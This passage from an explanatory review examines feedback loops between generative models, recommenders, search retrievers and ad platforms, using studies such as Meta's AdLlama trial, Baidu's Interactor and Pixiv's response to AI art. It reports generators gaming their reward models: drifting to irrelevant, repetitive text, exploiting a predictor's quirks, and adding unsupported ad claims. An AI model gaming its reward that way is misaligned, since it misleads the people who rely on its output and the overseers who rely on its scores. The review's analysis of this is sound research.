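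Yang and colleagues measured the variety of categories in each shopper's list, the overlap between shoppers' lists, the share of the catalogue that at least one shopper saw, and how unevenly the showings were spread across products. The overlap score is the number of products two lists share divided by the number of distinct products across the two lists. Two lists of five products with two in common score 2/8, or 0.25.

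Exposure narrowed in most runs, usually faster with the traditional recommenders. For office products, the average overlap after 15 cycles was 0.223 for SASRec, 0.138 for Mamba4Rec, 0.108 for TIGER and 0.064 for OneRec. For toys, TIGER had the lowest overlap, at 0.014, and OneRec had the highest, at 0.057. All four systems also concentrated showings on fewer products over time. On a scale where 0 means equal showings and 1 means that one product gets them all, SASRec went from 0.598 to 0.907 on toys. TIGER started out more concentrated and changed less, going from 0.933 to 0.970. Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to narrowing. The results support this more strongly for the variety of categories than for the concentration on popular products.

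In the generative recommenders, the coarser product codes lost more variety than the finest one. For office products, TIGER's variety fell by 53.6% at the first and coarsest code, 40.4% at the second and 13.4% at the third. OneRec's losses were more even, at 18.4%, 18.9% and 13.4%. TIGER's ten most common first codes accounted for 27.0% of the office products it showed in the first cycle and 86.6% in the last. A shopper might therefore still see many different pens while whole categories of other products stopped appearing.

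The method of building the codes and the size of the model both affected how much variety was lost. Engineers can build the codes from product descriptions or from purchase patterns. For TIGER on office products, codes from purchase patterns lost more variety, probably because they place popular products close together, so some of the narrowing is present before the loop begins. On toys, OneRec showed the opposite at the finer codes, so neither method is reliably safer. Also on toys, a OneRec model with 3 billion parameters still used 233 of the 256 possible codes at the finest level after 15 cycles, while one with 0.5 billion used 70. The difference between model sizes was smaller for office products.

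Yang and colleagues did not calibrate their agents against real shoppers. They also ran each set-up only once, so some of the differences between systems could be due to chance. The agents had to pick one of the five products every time, whereas real shoppers can ignore the list, search for something else or leave, which might slow the narrowing.

### Machine-written reviews as training data

Machine-made content can affect a recommender as training material even if no viewer sees it. *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (Ziv, Unger and Geva, 2026) tested this with 56,593 TripAdvisor hotel reviews from 2002 to 2012, before chatbots could have written them. GPT-4o-mini produced two substitutes for each review, one by polishing the guest's text and the other by writing a new review from the guest's scores and facts about the hotel. Ziv and colleagues then trained the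 same recommender on each set of reviews and had it predict star ratings.

The machine-written reviews were more alike than the originals. The originals expressed 22 of the 28 emotions that a classifier looked for, the polished reviews 14 and the fully synthetic ones 9. The vocabulary shrank from about 193,000 different words in the originals to 103,000 in the polished reviews and 18,000 in the synthetic ones. Predictions worsened far less, with the typical error rising from 1.014 stars with the original reviews to 1.029 with polished ones and 1.052 with synthetic ones. With no review text the error was 1.154 stars, so even synthetic reviews improved predictions considerably.

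The recommender's accuracy depended more on the reviews used to train it than on those it received at test time. A model trained on human reviews did just as well when Ziv and colleagues replaced the test reviews with synthetic ones (an error of 1.011), while one trained on synthetic reviews did worse on both kinds. Instructing GPT-4o-mini to use an encouraging tone recovered part of the loss, cutting the error from 1.052 to 1.030.

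Greater uniformity in the text did not make the recommendations more uniform. The recommender trained on synthetic reviews suggested slightly less popular hotels, on average, than the one trained on human reviews, and drew them from about as many regions. This is mild evidence that more uniform content does not automatically lead to more uniform rankings. However, every synthetic review was based on scores from a guest who had stayed at the hotel, and a platform that also invented the scores would lose that information. The study also ran this process only once, so it cannot show whether the small loss of accuracy would build up if new guests chose hotels from the recommendations and a program then wrote their reviews.

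### Whether search models favour machine-written text

A loop would strengthen further if rankers placed machine-written text above human text with the same meaning. Dai and colleagues reported this pattern in 2024 and called it source bias. They studied neural retrievers, which pick out the passages that best fit a search query. A retriever turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and adds up the results to get a score. To compare sources fairly, researchers use a language model to rewrite every passage in a collection, then add the rewrites to the collection and check which version ranks higher.

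Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the original result with four retrievers. Because all four had been trained on MS MARCO, a large set of queries matched with relevant passages, they also tested retrievers from before that stage. One of these, Contriever, favored human text. On a set of scientific claims, it ranked the correct human passage first for 27.7% of queries and the machine rewrite first for 22.7%. After training on MS MARCO, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%. Another, E5, initially strongly favored machine text on the scientific claims and human text on general questions. After the same training, it favored machine text on both.

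*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reached the same conclusion on a larger scale, with 13 retrievers and 14 data sets. It measured the human share of the top five results minus the machine share, with higher places counting more. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine text on all 14 data sets, and 61 of these 70 results were statistically significant. The average was about −0.10, or a split of roughly 55 to 45 in favour of machine text. Results for the other eight retrievers were mixed, and one of them, BCE, strongly favoured human text on several data sets. The machine passages were often shorter, but lengthening them did not reverse the preference.

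These results partly rebut the earlier work. The preference is real in a common class of search models, but it comes from their training and isn't built into neural search.

Huang and colleagues trace retrievers' preference for machine-rewritten text to the relevance labels used in training. Training raises the scores of passages marked relevant and lowers the scores of others. In MS MARCO, the relevant passages also tend to be more fluent and use slightly more specific wording than the rest of the collection. A retriever can therefore gain accuracy by giving that style higher scores whatever the query. Machine rewrites differ from human originals in the same direction, so they also receive higher scores.

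*Perplexity Trap* (2025) attributes retrievers' preference for machine text to its perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict, which is usually lower in machine text. Researchers generated documents with similar meaning but different amounts of randomness, and the more predictable ones tended to get higher relevance scores. Xion and Nejdl dispute that perplexity is the main cause. When they measured it with the retrievers' own internal representations, it agreed with relevance little better than chance. Huang and colleagues found only a tiny correlation between perplexity and scores, −0.02 to −0.03, across 57.6 million pairs of queries and documents. Those pairs cover many different subjects, so the small correlation doesn't rule out a larger effect between two versions of one passage. Retrievers may be responding to the style of machine text more broadly,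 with perplexity just the easiest part of it to measure.

If training causes the preference, engineers can reduce it. Huang and colleagues did so by training with non-relevant examples that matched the relevant ones in style. They also reduced it without retraining, by removing the part of each passage's numerical representation that encoded style. Training can also strengthen the preference, which became pronounced when Xion and Nejdl trained retrievers on machine-written passages. A search company that uses its own past results as examples of relevance could strengthen the preference unintentionally, since each round would bring more machine text into the next training set.

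It is unclear how much of this applies to feeds. These are laboratory retrievers, and older keyword methods, still widely used for large collections, differ from them in that they vary in which source they favour, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025). A video feed mostly learns from clicks and viewing time. The same shortcut could appear there if the clips people finish happen to share a style with machine-made ones, which would depend on what the audience likes.

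### Generators that feed on their own output

Programs also rewrite, translate and illustrate material that other programs made. Repeated processing can change the content even if none of the programs are retrained. In model collapse, by contrast, the generators themselves change, and successive ones lose rare words and phrases first, as *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) shows with a very simple language model.

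In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, to LLaVA, a model that describes pictures. The generator drew a scene from a sentence, LLaVA described the picture in at most 50 words, and the description became the next prompt. They ran this loop from 100 deliberately varied sentences at seven levels of randomness, for a total of 700 runs of 100 rounds each. One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents during a fragile peace deal, moved on to people reading in a library, and ended with a luxurious red room.

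Most of the runs ended in one of a few kinds of scene, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and city streets at night. Hintze and colleagues sorted the endings into 12 groups and called the result "visual elevator music". More randomness increased the change at each step but did not prevent the convergence. Runs with other combinations of four image generators and four describing models also ended in clusters of similar images. The describing model seems to influence the chain more than the image generator does. The choice of describing model explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the content changed per step, and the choice of image generator explained only 0.2%.

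The count of 12 groups is uncertain because the sorting method places every image in a group, even if it fits poorly, and it found between 14 and 20 groups when applied to each level of randomness separately. The abstract's claim that all runs reached nearly identical pictures is also hard to reconcile with groups as different as food, sport and cathedrals. Every instruction to LLaVA included a request for "vivid, artistic terms". Repeating that request a hundred times could well push a chain toward dramatic lighting, and a plainer instruction might have produced different images.

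Other image chains differ in how quickly they appear to settle. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) reports that successive pictures were usually very similar from the second round on, so its main experiments use a single round. Small changes between rounds can still add up. In the runs by Hintze and colleagues, the amount of change per round levelled off after about 20 rounds, by which time the content had moved a long way from the original sentence. An earlier study, *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), found that photographs of toilets were the most stable of six subjects, yet fewer than 40% of the pictures in those chains contained a toilet from the tenth generation on.

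Text-only chains give less consistent results. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models asked to paraphrase their own paraphrases fall into repeating cycles, and that switching between models or prompts barely disturbs them. The outcome depended much more on the settings in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), in which Geng, Mohamed and colleagues put the opening sentences of books, film scripts and news reports through 50 rounds of rephrasing. When a model always chose its most likely next word, it soon stopped producing new sentences. One model alternated between "We start with a prologue" and "We begin with a prologue". When a model chose with some randomness, it kept producing new sentences for much longer, and alternating between prompts produced even more. Longer starting sentences also generally led to more variants.

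The studies disagree partly because they count different things. Geng and colleagues counted a sentence as new if a single word had changed, so a chain could produce fifty different sentences that all meant the same thing. Hintze and colleagues looked at meaning, where the loss was clear. New wording also doesn't prevent errors. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) repeatedly translates documents through several languages and back, and finds that the information becomes distorted.

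These chains have no audience choosing which pictures to keep. In a media loop, clicks would select among the outputs at every round, which could pull a chain away from lighthouses if people were bored with them, or keep it there if people liked them. The experiments show that a chain can become generic without any popularity signal, so a feed full of similar pictures does not by itself prove that engagement data caused the similarity.

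### From a mechanism to its size

Simulations are good at showing that a mechanism can work. In El and Zou's experiment, instructing Qwen to stay faithful to the source was not enough to keep its posts faithful, though one could reasonably have expected it to be. Simulations can also help engineers find which settings matter, such as the labels in a search model's training data.

Simulations and laboratory experiments are much worse at showing how large an effect is in real media, because the researchers choose many of the quantities that determine it. The search experiments gave every human passage exactly one machine-written rival, but a real collection might have one for every hundred human passages, or fifty for each. Researchers also can't simply combine the results. Multiplying the threefold rise in Qwen's invented numbers by a 55 to 45 preference for machine text would not predict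 what happens in a feed, where a ranker trained on other data might demote those posts and readers might report them. None of the experiments connected a generator that learns from its audience to a ranker that learns from the same audience. To measure the effect of even one link, researchers need real people, some of them randomly assigned to a version of the system without that link.

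## Randomised tests in advertising

Ad platforms routinely run randomised tests because one company often controls every part of the loop. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has generators that produce ad creatives (the text, image or video of an ad). Its delivery system determines who sees each ad, and its logs record who clicked. Meta can therefore give some advertisers a generator that learned from clicks, give others one that did not, and compare the results within weeks. A news publisher that depends on a search engine does not control the search company's half of the loop.

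The same arrangement makes a closed loop easier to build in advertising than anywhere else in the media. The loop often stays open because the advertiser decides which texts to run.

On 29 July, Meta reported in its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that its end-to-end automated ad products, sold as Advantage+, were bringing in more than $75 billion a year at the current rate. Marketing Dive had reported a rate of over $60 billion from Meta's October 2025 call. Advantage+ accounts for nearly a third of Meta's ad revenue, which was $59.4 billion for the quarter. However, these products also automate audiences, placements and budgets, and an ad that runs through them can still have human-written text. Meta's example customer, an Indian clothing brand, had adopted the automated audience, placement and budget tools.

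Nine million small businesses use at least one of Meta's AI creative tools. This figure is a better guide to how much advertising AI generates, though it doesn't measure how many of those businesses' ads the tools made. Meta also announced a product that helps advertisers translate "real performance signals into their next creative decision". This comes close to automated commissioning, but the advertiser or its agency can still say no.

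### How AdLlama learned from clicks

In November 2023, Meta added a language model to the tool advertisers use to set up ads. An advertiser types a text, the model suggests variations, and the advertiser can accept, edit or ignore them. An ad can run with up to five versions, and the delivery system favours the ones that perform best. The first model had 7 billion parameters and was trained to imitate a curated set of rewritten ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor, AdLlama, which was also trained on clicks.

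Its training data came from tests that advertisers had long run of several human-written texts for one ad, keeping the image, title and targeting the same. Jiang and colleagues collected about 7 million pairs of these ads in English, with each version shown at least 2,000 times, and marked the version with the higher click-through rate in each pair as preferred.

They then trained a reward model to give each text a score, r, such that

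chance that text 1 beats text 2 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 means 73%. A model trained to predict click-through rates directly was worse at ordering similar texts, which is what matters here.

On pairs held out from training, the reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time, only slightly better than chance. Some of its errors come from noise in the data. Suppose one text has a true click rate of 3.2% and another has 3.0%. With 2,000 showings each, the better text would get more clicks only about 64% of the time, so even a model that always picked the better text would often disagree with the recorded result.

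Another problem with the pairs is that the tool that ran these tests also optimised delivery during them, so it may have sent the two versions of an ad to different kinds of people. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference in clicks within a pair to the text, since everything else about the ad is the same. If the audiences differed, some of that difference reflects the tool's choice of audience, and the generator learns from that choice as well as from the text.

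In the last step, Jiang and colleagues trained the language model to score highly, with the usual penalty β for drifting from the original model and a new penalty α for length. Training pushes up the

average of (predicted score − β × distance from the original model − α × length of the text)

The researchers added the length penalty because the model drifted towards text that was too long. The penalty subtracts α for every token (a word or piece of a word), so an extra sentence has to raise the predicted score by more than the penalty it adds.

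Even with the penalty, enough training produced texts that a reader could see were irrelevant or repetitive, while their predicted score kept rising. Jiang and colleagues therefore stopped training early. They compared saved versions of the model using a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small set of human judgements.

### The AdLlama test

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta gave AdLlama to 17,217 randomly chosen advertisers in the United States and an improved imitation model to another 17,632. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate (p = 0.0296), roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for the increase of about 0.7% to 13%. Without adjustment for advertisers' past performance and other traits, the rates were 3.44% and 3.04%, a relative difference of 13%. It is therefore fairly clear that AdLlama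 raised click-through rates, but uncertain by how much.

Both groups had a language model, so the 6.7% measures what training on clicks added to a model that already imitated good ads. It doesn't show whether machines write better ads than people.

Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations (19.9 on average against 16.8), though they made about the same number of ads. Jiang and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions, but it complicates the main result. A delivery system with more versions to choose from can find a better one even if the average text is no better, so the test cannot separate the effect of better writing from that of wider choice. This makes little difference to Meta's revenue, but it limits what the test can show about what the generator learned.

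Jiang and colleagues used clicks as a proxy for purchases throughout. Most of these advertisers want purchases, but purchases are rare, so the researchers judged them too noisy to train on. Ad text that promised more than the shop could deliver might gain clicks but lose sales, and the reward model would score it as a success.

The feedback loop in this test was also incomplete in two places. Advertisers chose which texts ran, so they could leave out exaggerated claims they disliked. And AdLlama's training data came only from historical ads that people had written. Clicks on AdLlama's own ads were not added to that data during the test, although Jiang and colleagues suggest adding them as a next step.

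### Fifty versions of one email

A company can also leave the generator alone and search harder among its outputs. Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, describe a system at Meta that does this. They trained a small predictor, with about a billion parameters, on one advertiser's past experiments. Then, starting from a human-written text,

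1. a language model writes five alternatives;
2. the predictor ranks them;
3. the language model studies the ranking, writes a critique and produces five more;
4. the predictor ranks all ten.

The system repeats this many times in parallel and passes the best text from each run to human reviewers. The approved texts then compete in a live test.

Lee and colleagues stop after one round of refinement because more rounds made the results worse. To show this, they trained two predictors on separate sets of past experiments, using one to guide the writing and the other as an independent check. The table gives the average gain over the first drafts, on the predictors' own scale.

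| Predictor | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided the writing | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Independent | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

In the second round, the guiding predictor's score rose slightly, while the independent predictor's score lost more than a third of its earlier gain. By then the language model was largely exploiting quirks of the guiding predictor. The independent predictor is only a stand-in for real readers, but it wasn't used to guide the writing, so it is a fair check for this kind of exploitation.

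The main live test was a promotional email sent to 5.1 million people and scored by how many opened it. People wrote 10 of the 50 versions, and the system refined the other 40 from human texts. The best machine version had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human one, and the top six versions were all machine-made.

Because there were 40 machine-made versions and only 10 others, the best version was more likely to be machine-made even if both kinds were equally good. In that case, the top six would all be machine-made about 24% of the time. The larger number of machine-made versions probably doesn't explain a gap as large as 45%, though. If all 50 versions came from one normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20% of the mean, the best of 40 would beat the best of 10 by only about 10%. Random measurement error probably explains little of the gap either, since each version went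 to roughly 34,000 people in the first batch if the three batches were equal in size.

The rest of the ranking suggests a different explanation: the system seems to have produced a wide range of texts, many of them mediocre and a few excellent. Eight of the top ten versions were machine-made, which matches the machine share of all 50. Only 22 versions beat the human average, and at least two of those were human, so at most half of the machine versions did. The range is still commercially valuable, because writing 30 more emails by hand is expensive and an advertiser needs only one good one. But this is a result about searching and testing, and it gives little reason to think that the typical machine-made email beats the typical human one.

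The predictor could not have found the winner by itself, since it ranked that version 19th. The version it ranked first finished 43rd of 50, below the average human version. None of its top ten beat the best human email. Six versions did, and five of them were in its top 30. Lee and colleagues conclude that the predictor works for building a shortlist, but the evidence for this is thin, since 30 versions picked at random would include five or more of the six about 22% of the time. However, the predictor had already selected the 40 machine versions, which makes them harder to tell apart.

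The live test also had no control group of machine versions written without the predictor, so the 45.1% doesn't measure how much the predictor contributed. The evidence for the predictor comes mainly from the offline check in the table. AdLlama's test, by contrast, had a machine control group but no human one.

Two further campaigns gave similar results. In a push notification with 10 machine and 3 human versions, the best machine text won by 46.7%, and in another email with 25 machine and 7 human versions, it won by 36.2%. Both campaigns again tested more than three times as many machine versions as human ones. Lee and colleagues measured engagement and did not report purchase data.

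### Moving traffic to the winners

Testing 50 versions on equal shares of the audience is wasteful, because most people then receive a weak message. Lee and colleagues used Thompson sampling, which starts with equal shares. After each batch, it calculates the probability that each version is the best and divides the next batch in proportion to those probabilities.

Suppose an advertiser sends each of two emails to 1,000 people, and 200 open the first while 220 open the second. The second then has about an 86% chance of having the higher true open rate, so 86% of the next batch receive it. The other 14% receive the first, which allows its share to grow again if its lower open rate was due to chance. As evidence builds up, the weaker email's share shrinks towards zero.

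A simulation based on the main test's open rates compared two ways of testing 40 of the versions on 100,000 emails. When each version got an equal share of the emails, the open rate fell short of what sending everybody the best version would have achieved by 0.442 times the average human open rate. With Thompson sampling, which is adaptive, the shortfall was 0.156 times that average. Both methods then picked a version that beat the best human one in practically every run. At that size, the adaptive test loses fewer opens during the search but doesn't improve the final choice.

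Adaptive testing leaves the company with much less data on versions that start badly, because they receive little further traffic. Similarly, a feed ranker's records contain no responses to items it never showed. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem in their analysis of the two further campaigns by comparing versions only on the first, equal batch. A company that trained its next predictor on all the traffic would have to correct for the imbalance.

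### Search ads that refresh within hours

On two Chinese platforms, software writes several texts for each ad and chooses among them whenever someone searches. *HLLM-Creator* (Chen, Ran and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for search ads on Douyin, ByteDance's video app for the Chinese market. The system represents each user by up to 500 past ad clicks and sorts users into 256 groups with similar interests. For each ad, it predicts which groups would be most interested and writes titles for them. A title might mention "professional women", for example, or stress health and leave out the low price. The system processes every active campaign about every five hours. Filters remove titles with invented facts or sensitive terms, and a selection program then picks one title per ad for each search.

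In a live test, the personalised titles raised advertiser value by 0.297%. Advertiser value is conversions (purchases or other actions that advertisers pay for) multiplied by the advertisers' bids. A broader measure, which Chen and colleagues call the advertiser score, rose by 0.476%. Among the ads where a personalised title was selected, click-through rate rose by 1.789%. These gains are small partly because the existing system already used machine-made titles, including ones that responded to the search query. The click and conversion figures cover different sets of ads, so the gap between them does not show that most of the extra clicks failed to produce conversions.

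Accuracy was a much bigger problem. Chen and colleagues had another language model write the training titles, and only about a quarter passed a check for invented facts. The generator was trained to imitate those that passed. Before the final filters, 75% of its own titles passed the same kind of check, compared with 60% for a similar general-purpose model. Clicks shaped its representation of each group's interests, but its training did not reward bolder claims for attracting more clicks.

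Baidu's system does reward clicks, along with two other things. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *INTERACTOR*, present a generator that writes the longer descriptions under the titles of search ads. Its reward is a weighted sum:

reward = 1 × useful knowledge + 2 × match with the advertiser's page + 5 × predicted click-through rate

Language models set the first two terms to 0 or 1 by applying written rules. The third comes from a click model that retrains daily on the previous day's searches. Predicted click-through rates are around 12%, so the third term is worth about 0.6. A description with an unsupported claim loses 2 points, and the claim would have to raise the predicted click-through rate by 40 percentage points to make up for it. In practice, accuracy therefore counts for more than clicks, despite the large weight on clicks.

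The judges also explain their decisions, and the generator uses the explanations to revise its drafts. One draft advertised electric pianos with free shipping. The judge found no mention of free shipping on the advertiser's page, and the next draft dropped the claim and added advice on choosing a keyboard. Between the second-to-last and final drafts, the share that matched the advertiser's page rose from 79.8% to 87.2%, while the predicted click-through rate fell from 12.5% to 12.4%. Wei and colleagues explain that earlier drafts may contain attractive but unsupported claims, which the judges then remove.

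The tension between approval and accuracy that El and Zou found with simulated audiences appears here too, but resolving it lowered predicted clicks by only a tenth of a percentage point. The written explanations were essential. A version of the generator that received only pass or fail marks matched the page just 70.6% of the time. All these accuracy figures may be somewhat too high, because they come from a language model applying the same rules used in training, and in a sample of 200 the training judge agreed with human annotators only a little over 80% of the time.

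The live test covered more than 140,000 advertisers and 60 million showings. Ad revenue rose by 0.74%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13% to 1.40%. Human graders compared 400 descriptions from each group and gave the new ones their top grade 7 percentage points more often. Interactor has served most of Baidu's search ad traffic since late May 2026. Advertisers authorise the use of generated text in advance and automatic filters check the results, so a description can reach the public without anyone reading it first. Interactor, with its daily click model, is the closest of the tested systems to a closed loop, though people still grade a random sample every month and can respond to complaints.

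### Video ads made for one viewer

The systems described so far all write text in advance. In *NextAds*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose generating a video ad for one particular viewer just before it is shown. One program would plan the ad from the viewer's history, a second would make it, a third would check its quality and legality, and a fourth would turn the viewer's reactions into instructions for the next version. If the viewer swiped away early, the next ad would open faster. A series of ads for an espresso machine might begin with a rushed weekday morning and end with an invitation to buy. The design is intentionally a closed loop, and no person approves any step.

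Xu and colleagues have not tested their personalised video ads on live viewers. They built two benchmarks, one for standalone ads and one for ads inserted into another video, each with 50 user histories and five suitable products per user. They made the videos with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Sora 2 and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash score them from 0 to 10. For standalone ads, the score for matching the viewer's interests rose from 1.52 with generic ads to 5.09 with personalised ones, while the score for variety among the ads for one viewer fell from 7.10 to 6.57. For inserted ads, the match score rose from 2.24 to 8.32 and the variety score fell from 9.64 to 2.80.

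The collapse is partly a result of the set-up. All five inserted ads for a viewer had to blend into the same host video, a constraint the generic ads did not have, so similar scenes were almost inevitable. The drop for standalone ads is a fairer measure of the effect of personalisation, and it is modest. Personalisation also caused stranger errors. An Adidas ad for someone interested in Nike might include shapes resembling Nike's logo, because the generator treated the viewer's interest in Nike as a visual instruction.

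Generating a video each time an ad is shown is still slow and expensive, so Xu and colleagues suggest making in advance the ads likely to be needed, or generating a new one only when the expected gain exceeds the cost. They also worry about privacy and a system that gradually learns which form of persuasion works on each person. A test that counted only conversions would record that learning as an improvement.

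### Truthfulness, variety and repeated cycles

None of the live tests compared the truthfulness of the ads that people saw. The Facebook test counted clicks and the email tests counted opens, so the published results don't show whether the winning texts exaggerated more. Douyin and Baidu checked for unsupported claims, but only offline and against the advertiser's own material, so a description could pass by matching a dishonest landing page. Meta could partly answer the question at little expense by having people compare the texts from both groups in the AdLlama test with what the advertisers were selling.

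Variety has received even less attention. Baidu measured how much ten candidate descriptions for the same ad differed from one another, and Interactor scored slightly higher than its rivals (0.732 against 0.715 for the previous system, where higher means more varied). Homogenisation would be more likely to appear between advertisers, when thousands of them use one model that has learned one idea of what draws clicks. Jiang and colleagues say future work should consider the diversity of ads across the platform, but their test did not measure it.

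Effects that build up slowly are harder to detect in these tests because the same person can be in both groups. Meta randomised advertisers, so a Facebook user could see ads from both groups. If the AdLlama ads made that user more sceptical of advertising in general, clicks would fall in both groups and the comparison would not show the effect. Baidu randomised page views, so one person's searches could be in both groups. Wei and colleagues report no significant change in daily users or in users' long-term value, but this offers limited reassurance because largely the same people were in both groups.

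Competition between ads creates a further difficulty, because some of AdLlama's extra clicks may have been diverted from ads in the control group. If so, the advantage would shrink once every advertiser had the tool, and a test covering only some advertisers would overstate the benefit of giving it to all of them. Detecting either effect would require assigning viewers, rather than ads or searches, to one version of the system for months.

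The delivery system also keeps changing. On the July 2026 call, Meta credited new ad models with an 8.3% increase in ad clicks and a 15.7% increase in conversions on Facebook. A generator trained on older clicks has learned what worked with the audiences that an earlier delivery system selected, and retraining it on newer clicks would make it reflect the new system's selections. Randomised tests usually hold one side of the loop fixed while varying the other, so they don't show what happens when both adapt to each other.

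Baidu's monthly grading comes closest to providing evidence over many cycles. In June 2026, after Interactor took over most of the traffic, graders gave their top mark 9 percentage points more often than in the first three weeks of May. The click model had retrained daily in between, with no visible drop in quality. The comparison is between months rather than randomly assigned groups, and a month is short. Still, the result counts against the idea that such a loop must degrade quickly when it optimises partly for accuracy.

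## How producers respond when ranking or tools change

Researchers can rarely use randomised tests to study how producers respond to a new ranking rule, because platforms usually change the rule for everyone at once. If the change affects one group of items or producers much more than another, researchers can still estimate its effect by comparing the two groups. Suppose likes on videos rise by 30% after a change that mainly affects videos, while likes on pictures rise by 10%. The 10% may only reflect a busy month, so researchers treat the extra 20 percentage points as the effect of the change. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the change.

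Researchers also have to separate the effects of ranking from those of producers' behaviour. Reactions to news can fall because a feed shows less of it or because publishers post less. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) therefore compares reactions to 5.2 million posts by 40 US news organisations with how often those organisations posted.

### Instagram's push for video

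On 3 May 2022, Instagram announced a test of a full-screen feed that gave more room to video. On 30 June, it said it would turn all videos shorter than 15 minutes into reels, its short-video format. Users, including Kim Kardashian and Kylie Jenner, protested, and by 28 July the company had promised to reconsider and scaled back the full-screen feed.

Bauer and Soulié (2025), in *The impact of recommender system changes on production and consumption of news*, followed 20 French newspapers and magazines through these changes, using 23,283 posts from February 2022 to April 2023. They compared engagement (likes plus comments) on posts with video and posts with only pictures. They report that engagement with video rose 45% relative to pictures after the announcement. A later version, Soulié and Bauer (2025), *The impact of recommender systems on production and consumption of news*, gives 44%.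 The 45% is an estimate of 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, which converts to a gain of 57% (e^0.45 = 1.57), with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 95%.

The table converts their estimates for each stage in the same way. All changes are relative to the months before the announcement.

| Period | Engagement per picture post | Engagement per video post | Video relative to pictures | Share of posts with video |
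|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2022 | −21% | +6% | +34% | +4 points |
| July 2022 | −39% | +13% | +84% | +1 point |
| August 2022 onward | −9% | +40% | +54% | +6 points |

At first, video improved relative to pictures mainly because pictures lost engagement. Part of the July drop may be seasonal, but an outlet that kept posting pictures was losing engagement whatever the cause. As in the AdLlama test, some of the gain may also have come from the comparison group.

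The outlets were slow to shift to video. It made up 23% of their posts before the announcement, 25% from May to August and 31% after that. The lasting rise began only in September, four months after the announcement and more than a month after the retreat. Bauer and Soulié explain the delay by the higher cost of video and by doubt about whether it would be worthwhile. The outlets seem to have watched their own figures. They were more likely to post a video after a week in which their videos had drawn more engagement, and less likely after a week in which their pictures had done well.

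Eight of the outlets, including *Le Monde* and *Elle*, account for nearly all of the shift. Their video share rose from 18% to 34%, while the share at the other twelve barely changed. By the end, the outlets were posting almost twice as many videos as at the start and about the same number of picture posts.

The evidence on production is weaker than the evidence on engagement. Instagram changed the feed for every outlet, so the 5-point average rise in video share (4 points in the later version) comes only from comparing outlets before and after the change. September is also when French newsrooms return from the summer, and TikTok gave publishers a reason to make video regardless of Instagram's change. The timing and the link to each outlet's own figures make some effect of the ranking change likely, but they don't show how large it was.

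The change in production outlasted Instagram's retreat. It is less clear whether video's advantage with the audience lasted as long. Bauer and Soulié call it persistent, and the average from August onward supports them, but their week-by-week estimates fade by November. If the weekly figures are right, the outlets made most of the extra videos after the reward for them had shrunk.

### What image generators did to human artists

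A new tool can change the competition for attention even if the ranking system stays the same. On 3 October 2022, the company behind NovelAI launched an image generator that was unusually good at anime and manga styles. By November, 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv, a large Japanese art platform, were AI-generated, compared with 4% of comics. Comics were harder to generate because a character has to look the same in every panel.

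*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) used that difference to compare illustrators with comic artists. Fewer than 0.5% of the artists already on Pixiv switched to making mainly AI images, so the results almost entirely reflect artists who did not adopt the tool. Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists. New bookmarks per illustration, which viewers use to save posts, fell by between 28.5% and 32.4%. Some of that gap could come from viewers who moved from illustrations to comics, and the bookmark trends had already diverged in the two months before the launch. Both problems make the estimated loss of attention less certain.

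Illustrators who joined after the launch made about 90% of the AI content. Those who mainly used AI posted 15.3 works a month, compared with 1.6 for established illustrators.

Kim and colleagues then counted the AI images posted for each franchise, such as *Pokémon*, which they could do because most posts on Pixiv are fan art. Their estimates imply that if monthly AI posts in a franchise equaled 30% of its earlier monthly volume, bookmarks per human post fell about 30% further than in a franchise with no AI posts. Uploads fell only about 4% further, and that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.075). Attention therefore seems to have responded much more strongly than production, at least up to March 2023, when the analysis ends.

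The average also combines opposite reactions. The most productive 1% of illustrators cut their uploads by about 15%, while the least productive half raised theirs by 7%, perhaps because some used AI for sketches, a use that Pixiv's labels do not capture. Artists with links to paid work cut back more than the rest (14.3% against 9.4%). Illustrators whose subjects were most crowded with AI users began to avoid the tags most popular with those users and to draw for more franchises.

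Artists might withdraw because of a platform's stance on AI as well as lost attention. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* covers two Chinese art platforms that took opposite positions. Creators became less active on Lofter after it launched an image generator, and more active on Graffiti Kingdom after it banned AI art. The paper attributes both reactions to what artists inferred from the policies about the platform's attitude. That explanation fits Pixiv less well, since an outside company launched NovelAI, but it suggests that not every fall in uploads is a response to competition.

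### Markets where people pay

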